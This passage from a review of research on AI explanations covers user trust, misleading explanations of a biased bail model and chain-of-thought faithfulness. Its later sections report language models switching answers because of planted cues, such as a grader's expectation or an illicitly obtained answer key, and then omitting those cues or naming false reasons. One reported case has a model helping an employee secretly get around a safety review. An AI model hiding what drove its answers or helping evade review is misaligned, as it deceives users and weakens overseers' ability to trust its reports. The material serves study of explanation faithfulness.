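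Participants in this experiment reported their own trust and did not have to act on the answers. With a rating of 4.5 out of 7, they might still have looked the matter up before doing anything. No group saw answers without explanations, so the experiment cannot show that the explanations created the trust. People might have trusted the bare answers just as much, as they often trusted the bare labels on headlines.

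Fan and colleagues found that trust fell slowly, from about 4.9 to 4.5, as people worked through the questions, even though three-quarters of the answers were wrong.

### An experiment in which explanations helped

Some of the recent evidence is less discouraging. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people ten LSAT questions each, with answers from ChatGPT-5. They chose the questions so that six answers were right and four were wrong. One group saw only the AI's answers. The others also saw an explanation by the AI, an explanation by a human expert, or the probability the AI assigned to each possible answer.

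The researchers measured *agreement* (how often people chose the AI's answer when it was right) and *recovery* (how often they rejected a wrong answer and chose the right one). Recovery is harder here than in a yes-or-no task, because a person who rejects the AI's answer still has to choose the correct one from the remaining options.

| What people saw | Agreement with right answers | Recovery from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
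|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

In this experiment, the AI's explanations made people more likely to follow its right answers and to correct its wrong ones. People who saw the explanations were the only group to do better than the AI, which was right 60 per cent of the time. About two-thirds of the gain in accuracy came from following right answers more often, and the rest from correcting wrong ones. People who saw only the answers would have done better by accepting all of them, so the explanations helped partly by overcoming excessive doubt.

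The evidence is stronger for the gain in accuracy than for the gain in recovery. Each group had only 20 people, who saw four wrong answers each, so the rise from 27.5 to 47.5 per cent is a rise from 22 corrected answers to 38 out of 80. Cohen and colleagues report that recovery differed across the four groups, but when they compare pairs of groups directly, they compare accuracy, not recovery. The paper also gives identical test statistics for both measures, so one set may be a copying error.

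Even with the best explanations, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes. They rated those explanations highest for clarity, understanding and trust, and could not have learned from these ratings how many errors they were missing.

#### The same kind of help on visual puzzles

Cohen and colleagues got very different results with visual puzzles, in which people work out the rule behind a grid of shapes and choose the missing piece. One hundred people each tried ten difficult puzzles. Those without help solved 24.6 per cent, while those who saw an AI's answers, six of which were right, solved between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent. Adding an explanation, a heat map or probabilities made no significant difference to accuracy.

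People who read explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, recovered from only 16.2 per cent of the wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group, compared with 37.5 per cent for people who saw probabilities. The differences across the groups narrowly missed statistical significance, and they may not be due to the type of help. The explanations came with Claude's answers, while the probabilities came with answers from a specialised puzzle-solving system. The two systems may have made different mistakes, and people are more likely to accept some mistakes than others.

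In a smaller experiment, 27 people first solved a puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then an explanation. They could change their answer after seeing each one.

| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate but no more confident, whereas its explanation raised only their confidence. This design separates the two effects more cleanly than most because each person serves as her own comparison. The rise in confidence was small, but it is a risk in itself because people who feel surer of a wrong answer have less reason to check it.

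### Whether the user can check the reasoning

These cases may differ in whether the explanation lets people verify the AI's answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people make better decisions only when they make this possible. On this view, an explanation is useful if checking it takes less effort or knowledge than solving the problem from scratch. For example, someone who could not have solved an arithmetic problem may still be able to spot a wrong step in a worked solution.

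The LSAT results fit this idea well. The text of a logical reasoning question contains everything a person needs to answer it. An explanation for a wrong answer has to contain a misreading of that text or a faulty inference from it, and a careful reader can find the fault without looking anything up.

Predicting incomes and exam results is at the other extreme. An explanation might be that a student will probably pass because she studies for several hours a week and has never failed a class. Both facts may be correct and relevant, and she may still fail. A reader who checks the explanation will find nothing wrong with it, because the facts do not determine the outcome. Such explanations can make a prediction seem more reasonable, but they help people very little in telling which predictions will turn out wrong.

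News headlines fall in between. The deceptive explanations introduced new claims, such as the bus tour, that people could not verify from the screen, but people could check whether the reason supported the label. Danry and colleagues report that explanations of false headlines misled people less when the reason did not logically support the label. In the paper's regression, this lowered the average rating from 2.58 to 2.35. The paper found no such effect for true headlines.

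That result needs some caution. According to the paper, the analysis covers only people who saw explanations, but the table covers all 11,780 ratings, including those from people who saw labels alone. If the table is right, part of the difference may come from the headlines themselves. A check on logic would also miss deceptive explanations that argue validly from false premises.

Fan and colleagues found a similar pattern with exam questions. People trusted wrong answers much less than right ones in mathematics and logic, where they can often test the reasoning themselves. In biology and medicine, where most people would have to look up the facts, they trusted the wrong answers more.

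| Subject | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |

Politics and history don't fit this account well, because they also depend on facts, though perhaps more people knew those facts. Question difficulty also mattered. People trusted wrong answers 1.29 points less than right ones on easy questions, but slightly more than right ones on hard questions.

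#### Why checkable explanations can still fail

The visual puzzles show that it is not enough for an explanation to be checkable in principle. The whole grid is on the screen, so a person could test any rule the AI proposes. But she has to match a sentence about shapes and rows to every panel, which may take nearly as much effort as solving the puzzle. Most people could not solve these puzzles alone, and many may have given up on checking because it was also too hard.

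Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions, but their explanations made people more likely to accept answers whether or not they were right. Cohen and colleagues took their expert-written explanations from that earlier study. People who read them did only somewhat better than people who saw bare answers, and much worse than people who read ChatGPT-5's explanations. The questions were of the same type, so the difference between the two studies' results must involve the explanations, the participants or chance. ChatGPT-5 may have set out its reasoning in a way that made mistakes easier to see, but Cohen and colleagues did not test this.

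People also have to notice what a check reveals. Most of the damage from the biased model remained even though the clinicians could see that the heat maps pointed to irrelevant parts of the X-ray and had the training to know what that meant. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output but not how, so a clinician can easily supply a sensible reason of her own.

None of these experiments varied only how easy an explanation was to check. The experiments with logic questions and those with student records also differed in their AI models, participants and kinds of answer. Ease of checking is the most plausible single reason for the pattern, but the evidence for it is still indirect.

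In the exam-question experiment, how well people distinguished right from wrong answers varied with age and education. People aged 18 to 24 trusted wrong answers only 0.14 points less than right ones. For people over 65 the difference was 1.07 points, although there were few of them. People with bachelor's and master's degrees distinguished right from wrong answers better than people with less formal education, possibly because they knew more of the answers.

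Danry and colleagues found that people who rated themselves as knowing more about a topic were more likely to believe false headlines that came with deceptive explanations. Overconfidence may be the reason, but people rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's verdict, so a deceptive explanation may have made them feel informed. Scores on a short test of reflective thinking made no significant difference, although they had predicted resistance to false news in earlier research.

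In the puzzle experiment, people who were more confident in their own answer were less likely to switch when the AI disagreed. Each extra point on the five-point confidence scale reduced the odds of switching by about 42 per cent. Justified confidence therefore protects people from bad advice, but people who are wrongly confident can miss out on good advice.

The coaching app's user can check part of its explanation by looking at her meter and confirming that her evening glucose is high. But she would not learn from this about the partner's bonus or the danger of cutting carbohydrates without changing her insulin. A provider that wanted to mislead her would benefit from giving her a reason she could verify, as long as it was not the most important one.

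### Errors that put people in danger

Noticing that an answer is wrong is different from noticing that it is dangerous. None of the experiments above asked people how badly things could go if they followed bad advice, so they provide little evidence about the kind of false beliefs that Carli and colleagues call the "extremes of the interaction". It is still worrying that people trusted wrong answers most in medicine, where a wrong answer could do them the most physical harm, though they were answering exam questions and not deciding about their own treatment.

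Omeiza and colleagues put 39 people in a driving simulator as passengers in an automated car that explained its actions aloud. Some explanations were specific and others were vague, and the vague ones hid errors in the car's perception. For example, if a car mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian and says it is stopping for a pedestrian, a passenger who looks up can see the mistake. She couldn't detect it if the car said it was stopping for a road user, because a cyclist is also a road user.

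The mistake in that example did no harm, since the car stopped anyway, but a car that confuses cyclists with pedestrians may also misjudge how fast they will move, and its next mistake may be more serious. One could argue that the vague announcement is better because it tells the passenger what she needs to know without alarming her over a detail, but it also hides small, harmless errors, which are her main evidence of how well the car recognizes what is around it. If she never hears about them, she has less reason to watch the road and less warning that she might need to take over.

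For the same reason, passengers' feelings of safety are hard to interpret. A passenger who feels safe after a vague explanation may be right, or she may not have heard about the errors. To tell the difference, researchers would have to compare how safe people feel with how safe the car is. People may also pay less attention in a simulator because they know they are in no real danger.

The coaching app's sentence, "Your evening glucose is high," is vague in much the same way because it doesn't specify which reading it refers to. If the user took that reading before an insulin injection, her glucose may since have fallen a lot, and a low-carbohydrate dinner could push it dangerously low. A message that gave the reading's time and value would be just as easy to read, and she could see at once that the reading was four hours old.

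## Experiments on what users take the reasons to be

The coaching app's user thinks it chose the low-carbohydrate plan for her health. We know she is wrong because the example states how the app scores its plans. Researchers rarely know this much about a real product. The provider usually keeps the model private, and even full access to a modern neural network may not reveal what drove a particular output. Experiments on what people think a system's reasons are therefore mostly use models that the researchers built themselves or can rerun with something removed.

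### A biased bail model

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) built a model that law students would reject if they could see inside it, then tested whether a misleading explanation would make them accept it. The model predicted whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit a new crime. It used records of about 32,000 defendants from American state courts, with 37 inputs for each.

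The researchers first asked 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, which inputs such a model should use. The students most wanted it to leave out race and gender, and to consider previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and left out the other two. One of its rules classified a Black man who did not pay rent as risky. The whole model consisted of readable if-then rules like this one, so the researchers could show some students the model itself and others only an explanation of it.

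The explanations were also sets of if-then rules, and the researchers measured their *fidelity*, the proportion of cases in which an explanation's rules give the same result as the model. Fidelity concerns only outputs, so it differs from faithfulness. In the earlier lender example, income bands and postcode bands match for 96 of 100 applicants. If the model used only postcodes but the lender told applicants that it used income, the explanation would have a fidelity of 96 per cent and would be false for all 100.

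Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still leave out a prohibited input. In their proof, a permitted input always has the same value as the prohibited one, so a rule about either gives identical results. They also give a condition for less extreme cases:

$$L(E,B) + 2\epsilon_R + \epsilon_A \leq \epsilon_+$$

*B* is the model, *E* is the best explanation of it that can use any input, and *L(E,B)* is how often the two disagree. *ε_R* is how often the model disagrees with the best substitute model that uses only acceptable inputs. *ε_A* is the extra error from explaining that substitute with acceptable inputs alone, and *ε_+* is the most error users will tolerate. Suppose *E* disagrees with the model 1 per cent of the time, the substitute disagrees with it 2 per cent of the time, and *ε_A* is zero. The left side is then 5 per cent, so an explanation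 that hides the prohibited inputs exists if users accept 95 per cent fidelity. Such an explanation is likely to exist whenever the other inputs carry enough information to reconstruct race and gender.

The researchers adapted existing explanation software to ban some inputs and favour others, and generated three explanations of the same model. Forty-one of the students each saw either the model or one explanation, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

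| What students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation A | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation B | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation C | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Trust depended heavily on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation. Explanation A matched the model slightly better than the other two, but it convinced hardly anyone. Each group had only about ten students, so the difference between 70 and 88 per cent is about two people, which is weak evidence that mentioning jail and missed court dates helped. The gap between 10 and 70 per cent is much harder to attribute to chance.

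The students answered a question about deployment, not about which inputs the model used, so some of them might have suspected that other inputs stood in for race and accepted the model anyway. Their written reasons make this unlikely, because they were mostly about whether race and gender appeared in the explanation. The students seem to have mistaken a list of inputs that reproduces the model's decisions for a list of the inputs the model used, even though the researchers had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

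The remaining six students explored the model with an interactive tool, which could show, for example, how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. The group was very small, and the tool protects only people who think to ask about race and whose provider lets them ask.

### Questions an explanation cannot answer

People can also draw false conclusions from an accurate explanation that nobody designed to mislead them, by using it to answer a question it does not address. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The interviewees saw the score of an applicant called Alex and three explanations of it, one at a time: a feature attribution, a counterfactual and a set of curves. Each curve showed how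 Alex's score would change if one input changed and the others stayed the same.

For each explanation, the interviewees answered four questions: which inputs had mattered most, whether the current value of one input had helped or hurt Alex, whether increasing it would raise his score, and what he could change to reach a score of 50. None of the explanations contained the answers to all four. The interviewees usually read correctly what an explanation showed, but when it didn't contain the answer, they rarely said so and instead worked one out from their own assumptions.

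Four of the nine treated the feature attribution as advice, for instance by assuming that Alex should increase any input that had counted against him. This does not follow. In the earlier example, an input had a Shapley value of +12 although raising it would lower the score. Seven assumed that the inputs in the smallest counterfactual were the most important. All nine judged importance from the steepness or shape of the curves. But the curve for payment record can be steep even if an applicant's record is exactly average and did nothing to move her score away from the average.

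Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", after a software engineering term for simplifications that people can use correctly only if they know the details underneath. Showing more explanations did not reliably help. The three explanations together answered every question, but interviewees who saw them all tended to stick with a favourite and use the others to confirm what they already thought. One person decided from a curve that Alex's number of loans had helped him, then took the counterfactual's omission of that number as further proof. The interviewees also tried a chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation. Many of their misreadings persisted because its answers never explained what was wrong with their first inference.

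The researchers therefore built a second chatbot, the Explanation Navigator. When a user asks a question that the explanation on the screen cannot answer, the chatbot says so and explains why before showing one that can. A language model interprets the question and words the reply, while ordinary XAI software does the calculations.

An online experiment tested the chatbot with 316 people, who saw either feature attributions or curves. One group had only the explanation and a short note about what it showed. A second group used a restricted chatbot that explained the limits of the explanation but offered no alternative, and a third used the full version. After practising on two applicants, everyone answered ten questions about two new ones without the chatbot. For six of the ten, the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people gave that response.

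| Help during practice | Feature attribution | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Limits explained | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Limits explained and alternative shown | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People could have improved on these questions by choosing "cannot tell" more often, but they would have done worse on the four questions that the explanation did answer. With the full chatbot, they also did better on those four, by about 13 percentage points for both types of explanation. The restricted version may have made some people too cautious, since the overall scores for the curves imply that accuracy on the answerable questions fell slightly, from about 76 to 72 per cent.

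The people with chatbots also had more practice. They had to ask at least five questions about each of the first two applicants, and spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others. The test covered the same kinds of misreading that the researchers had found in the interviews and written into the chatbot's notes. The trial therefore shows that people can learn particular limits and apply them a few minutes later, but not that they learn to notice limits nobody has pointed out. Even the best group missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

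The groups did not differ significantly in how easy they rated the explanations to understand, so the ratings gave little sign of how badly people had misread them. People who had learned the limits of the feature attribution but got no alternative rated it as less detailed than did people who had learned nothing about its limits. A provider that chose its explanations by user ratings would have a reason not to disclose what they leave out.

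### Overrated understanding

Psychologists have found that people think they understand how a bicycle or a crossbow works until they have to explain it, an effect called the *illusion of explanatory depth*. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the same illusion in people who learn about a model from feature attributions. Forty people took part in moderated video calls, and 107 took part online by themselves.

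Participants acted as private lenders. They saw a table of 16 loan requests with a model's prediction of each borrower's risk of default. Shading in each cell showed the input's Shapley value for that borrower. For example, having three or more dependants lowered one borrower's predicted risk by 7 percentage points from a starting value of 32 per cent. Participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several stages.

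| Stage | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting its outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their own results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The prediction test had eight questions. Most asked people which of five ranges the model's risk estimate for a new borrower would fall into. People got an average of 2.85 right with a moderator and 2.66 online, while guessing would average 1.86. They had learned something, but much less than their ratings suggested.

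The best evidence for an illusion comes from the moderated sessions, where ratings fell as soon as people tried to put their understanding into words, before anyone had told them they were wrong. Online, ratings fell significantly only after people saw their results, which could be an ordinary reaction to a poor score. A rating of 4 meant knowing which inputs mattered more than others, and someone who knows this can still pick the wrong range for a particular borrower. So some participants may have judged their understanding correctly at first, then lowered their rating because the test required more than they had claimed to know.

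The explanations also accounted for only a small part of people's confidence. The online group gave an average rating of 4.33 after seeing only predictions, and the average rose by 0.42 after they saw explanations. Some of that rise may have come from longer exposure to the model, since no group spent the extra time without explanations.

Six of the moderated participants thought aloud, and their comments suggest how they went wrong. They all realised that the inputs affected one another, but they often built rules from a few striking cases. One decided that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk and overlooked the effect of gender. Feature attributions make this mistake easy because each one describes a single borrower. When inputs interact, having dependants may lower one borrower's predicted risk and raise another's. Some participants who came across irregular effects called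 the AI illogical. All nine people in the credit card interviews made a similar mistake by assuming that Alex's curves would hold for other applicants.

### Misread reasoning text

A language model's chain of thought looks like a record of how it reached its answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which parts of the text influenced later parts, which is a separate question from whether models report their real reasons. They used texts that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written while solving 15 school maths problems.

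To find out what a sentence depended on, the researchers deleted one earlier sentence, kept the others, and had the model write the sentence again with no random variation. If the new version had a clearly different meaning, they counted the deleted sentence as an influence. A separate language model compared the meanings, and the researchers discarded borderline cases.

Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions each. Every question marked a target sentence and four earlier ones, and asked which of the four would change the target if it were missing. Participants also saw how the changed sentence would begin. They were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and nobody scored above 48 per cent. Taking longer over a question did not help, and people with a scientific or technical background did no better than others. On half the questions,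 at least half the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40 per cent of the time.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without that remark the model would have gone on to something else. The more obvious choice is the earlier sentence that restates the problem and gives the length of a sprint.

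This example also reveals a weakness in the test. The problem itself states the length of a sprint, so the model could still find it there after the researchers deleted the sentence that repeated it. Deleting one sentence at a time misses an influence whenever the same information appears twice. Removing the remark about going step by step changed what the model wrote next, but this does not show that it would have changed the answer. Someone who picked the sentence about 60 metres may have followed the argument and still failed to predict how the model generates text. The low scores are good evidence that people cannot make such predictions by reading, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand why the model gave its answer.

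People's accuracy varied a great deal between the two models, although Levy and colleagues describe the failure as universal. People were right 37.8 per cent of the time for DeepSeek-R1, well above chance, but only 20.9 per cent of the time for Qwen-3, which is below chance. With Qwen-3, their ordinary reading habits seem to have led them to the wrong sentences.

### Explanations that sell an item

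Recommender systems, which suggest books, films or products, often come with explanations such as "people like you enjoyed this". A shop benefits from explanations that increase sales, whether or not they help customers choose. In 2005, Bilgic and Mooney devised a way to tell these effects apart. People rated a recommended book after seeing only the explanation, then rated it again after reading about the book itself. A higher first rating meant that the explanation had led the person to overestimate the book. Explanations that showed how similar users had rated the book had this effect. Explanations based on the book's content, or on the person's own past ratings, gave a more accurate impression.

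The average difference between the two ratings can hide mistakes. If an explanation makes people overrate half the books by two points and underrate the rest by two points, the average difference is zero, but the explanation would be useless for choosing between books. Researchers therefore also need to check whether the books people rate highly at first are the ones they rate highly later.

*Explaining recommendations* (Tintarev, 2009) similarly distinguishes effective explanations from persuasive or satisfying ones. An effective explanation helps people find things they will still like after trying them and reject things they would not like. To test whether an explanation helps people reject things, researchers have to include items that will disappoint them, which a shop has little reason to do. Tintarev also found that people differ in which features of an item matter to them, so an explanation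 that helps one customer choose may not help another.

These tests compare a user's opinion of an item after reading the explanation with her opinion after trying the item, so researchers can run them on a commercial product without knowing how it works. For the same reason, the tests cannot detect a false belief about why the system recommended something. Suppose the coaching app's user gives the low-carbohydrate plan four stars after reading the app's explanation and four stars again after a month on the plan. The explanation did not lead her to overrate the plan, but she does not know that the plan was at the top of the list because of the partner's bonus.

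## Tests of whether language models state their real reasons

With a language model, researchers can test the stated reasons for an answer more directly. They can change one thing in the question, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. Then they can compare whatever changed the answer with the reasons the model gave.

### The cue test

In most of these tests, researchers add a *cue* to the prompt, a piece of text that gives the model a bad reason to choose one answer. They first ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say C. They then ask the same question with an added line saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, they assume the cue was the cause and check whether the model's stated reasons mention the professor. The *disclosure rate* is the proportion of switched answers whose stated reasons mention the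 cue.

Suppose a cue changes a model's answers to 100 out of 1,000 questions, and 30 of the 100 explanations mention the cue. The disclosure rate is then 30 per cent. In the other 70 cases, a reader would find an argument for B, perhaps half a page of chemistry, but would not learn that the model had chosen C when the prompt did not mention the professor.

The rate covers only the 100 switched answers, so it does not show how often the model cites the cue when the cue made no difference. A model that cited the professor's opinion every time would score 100 per cent, but its readers could not tell when that opinion had affected the answer. Some answers may also have switched by chance. If 20 of the 100 did, and none of those 20 texts mentioned the professor, the model cited the cue in 30 of the 80 cases where the cue had an effect, or 37.5 per cent.

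Mentioning the professor's opinion is also different from admitting that it affected the answer. A text might include the opinion and a promise to work the problem out independently, then reach B through a faulty calculation. And the test covers only one influence. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that even a high disclosure rate does not show that the other steps in the text affected the answer, or that the text includes everything else that affected it.

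The cue test measures what the text discloses, not what users believe. A disclosure rate of 30 per cent does not mean that 70 per cent of users hold a false belief, because some will skip the text or doubt it. Full disclosure does not guarantee a true belief either, since Levy and colleagues found that people are poor at telling which parts of a reasoning text influenced the rest.

### Disclosure rates

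Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. One of their cues was to put the correct option in the same position in every example at the start of the prompt. According to Barez and colleagues, the models often picked the option in that position, their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern.

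In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran the test on *reasoning models*, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Their paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, reported disclosure rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended this to 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. The 498 questions came from 57 academic subjects and a set of graduate-level science problems. Young used the same six kinds of cue as Anthropic but worded them more explicitly, and each cue favoured a randomly chosen wrong option. One kind only reordered the options and switched few answers. The other five switched 10,276 answers, and Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, classified 69.7 per cent of their chains of thought as disclosing the cue.

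Young also used a second method, which counted a text as disclosing the cue if it contained certain keywords and sent the remaining texts to a panel of three other models. The overall rate by this method was 82.6 per cent.

| Cue | Answers switched | Disclosed, according to Claude | Disclosed, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
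| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tags around the question list it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods differ most on the professor because the keyword method counted any phrase like "the professor said", whereas Claude had to decide whether the text relied on the cue to reach its answer. Apparently, nearly all the texts mentioned the professor, but only about half presented his opinion as a reason for the answer. Someone reading the rest could easily conclude that the model had considered his opinion and then reached the same answer independently.

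By Claude's judgement, the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it depended little on a model's size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that the more explicit cues, a broader definition of disclosure and possible updates to the model explain the difference, so the higher score does not show that the model became more candid.

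These rates are for the chain of thought, which a user may never read. Young searched the chains of thought and the final answers for words related to the cue, and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young describes this as suppression, but the answers may have omitted the cue simply because they gave few reasons of any kind, as the prompt told the models to select one option. Either way, someone who read only the answer would be much less likely to learn about the cue.

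#### Noticing a cue and reporting it

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, ran a similar test on 11 models in December 2025 and found that only 20.7 per cent of replies mentioned the cue. Excluding one model with very few trials, which scored 57.1 per cent, the rates ranged from 2 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 48.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures are not comparable with Young's because they cover every question with a cue, including those where the model ignored the cue and answered correctly. In those cases, leaving out the cue did not mislead anyone about the model's reasons.

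Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed any hints or suggested answers, and 99.4 per cent of the replies were yes. Mehta concludes that models see the cues and choose not to report them. However, the cue was still in the conversation when Mehta asked, and the question indicated what to look for. A model could have found the cue at that point and answered yes, even if the cue had not affected its first answer.

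An open question gets a very different result. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave two Qwen models posts in which people described a personal dispute and asked who was in the wrong. Sometimes, when the user added an opinion, the model switched its verdict to match. The researchers took 150 of these switches for each model and asked the model why it had given that verdict. The smaller model named the user's opinion about 1 per cent of the time, and the larger one never did. With planted cues on academic questions, the figures were 9 and 38 per cent. A user who wonders why a model agreed with her is more likely to ask an open question than to ask about planted hints, so she would usually get reasons that leave out her own influence.

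Mehta also told models to look for cues and report any they found. Every reply to a question with a cue then counted as a report, but so did 68.2 per cent of the replies to questions without one. The real number of false reports may be much lower, because Mehta detected reports by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice". A reply saying "I notice no hints" would apparently count as a false report.

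### Everyday answers without planted cues

Few users tell a chatbot what a Stanford professor thinks, so cue tests reveal little about what influences ordinary answers. Karvonen and colleagues therefore looked for causes that nobody had planted. They took prompts mainly from a collection of real ChatGPT conversations and gave them to other models, collecting 30 replies to each prompt. A separate model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, read the replies, picked out an unexpected behaviour and proposed causes. It then edited the prompt to test each cause, collected new replies and counted how often the behaviour still occurred.

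One prompt contained a program with a function called randomNum(max, min). Given the numbers 10 and 2, the function returns a whole number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 replies, Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range, for example 2 to 9. When the investigating model renamed the two inputs *a* and *b*, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 replies. The original names had apparently led Gemma to treat the inputs as the limits of the range, even though its step-by-step account of the function was correct.

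In another case the stated reason was wrong. A user asked for a short story about two television shows from a list of 14, and Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 replies. Its chain of thought said the show had been "a big hit". But *Phineas and Ferb* was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only four replies out of 30, about as often as if it had picked two shows at random. The show's popularity may still have played some part, since being last could have counted against it, but its position on the list mattered far more than the chain of thought suggested.

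The choice was trivial, but the user would be making the same mistake that the coaching app causes. She would think the model had judged the shows on their merits, when it had mostly picked the first one on her list. If she were asking it to choose a treatment or a job applicant, she might want to know that the order of her list could decide the result.

A chain of thought can also omit a cause without naming a false one. One user asked for an alternative history in which the American president Woodrow Wilson was the world's first fascist dictator. Qwen3-8B wrote about a peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 replies. In 27 of the chains of thought, it planned the wars and alliances without discussing how to portray him. When a fictional name replaced Wilson's, only three replies described a peace-seeking leader, so the model's knowledge of the real man had evidently outweighed the request.

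Some causes are in text that the user cannot see. In one experiment, a model helped an employee secretly get around a safety review. The cause was a line telling the model to be "direct, honest, and bold" in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a provider usually writes. Even a user who suspected that something had influenced the reply could not have found that line by rereading her message.

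Karvonen and colleagues picked these examples by hand and have not measured how often models' everyday explanations misstate the causes of their behaviour. They also searched for unexpected behaviour, and their main dataset includes only cases with a clear cause that one edit can reveal. The examples show that models give false reasons without planted cues, but an audit of typical conversations would need a random sample.

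### Whether explanations help predict a model's behaviour

An explanation that omits something can still reveal a good deal about how a model decides. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. They also think cue tests will become less useful as models learn to ignore cues, because there will be fewer switched answers to examine.

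They converted seven datasets into yes-or-no or two-way questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or which group of pedestrians a car should hit. A model answered each question and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted how it would answer a similar question in which one or two details were different, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

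$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here *A* is the proportion of correct predictions. If the predictors are right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 79 per cent with them, the gain is 0.09 divided by 0.30, or 30 per cent.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Every model's explanations helped the predictors on average, with gains of 11 to 36.5 per cent. The predictors' accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The average gain ranged from 6 per cent for moral dilemmas to 42.8 per cent for questions about diabetes.

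The researchers call an explanation *highly misleading* if all five predictors get the related question wrong after reading it. This happened about 7 per cent of the time with frontier models, the most capable then available, and about 15 per cent of the time with the smallest models.

In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Both times it chose the option that killed the men, although it had not mentioned sex in its explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

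Some of the misleading explanations may still be accurate accounts of the first answer. Each model answered each question only once, so some reversals could be random variation. The predictors might also have been wrong about some questions even if they had seen no explanation. But a 7 per cent failure rate is still a problem for users, because a misleading explanation looks the same as the rest.

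An explanation can make a model's answers easier to predict without giving the real reasons for them, as the misleading explanations of the bail model showed. Any plausible explanation may help with prediction by suggesting which details usually matter in such cases.

Mayne and colleagues tested for this by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. This reduced the gain by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. They infer that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. By the same figures, however, another model's explanation provides roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of what the predictors learned could have come from a model with no access to the first one's workings.

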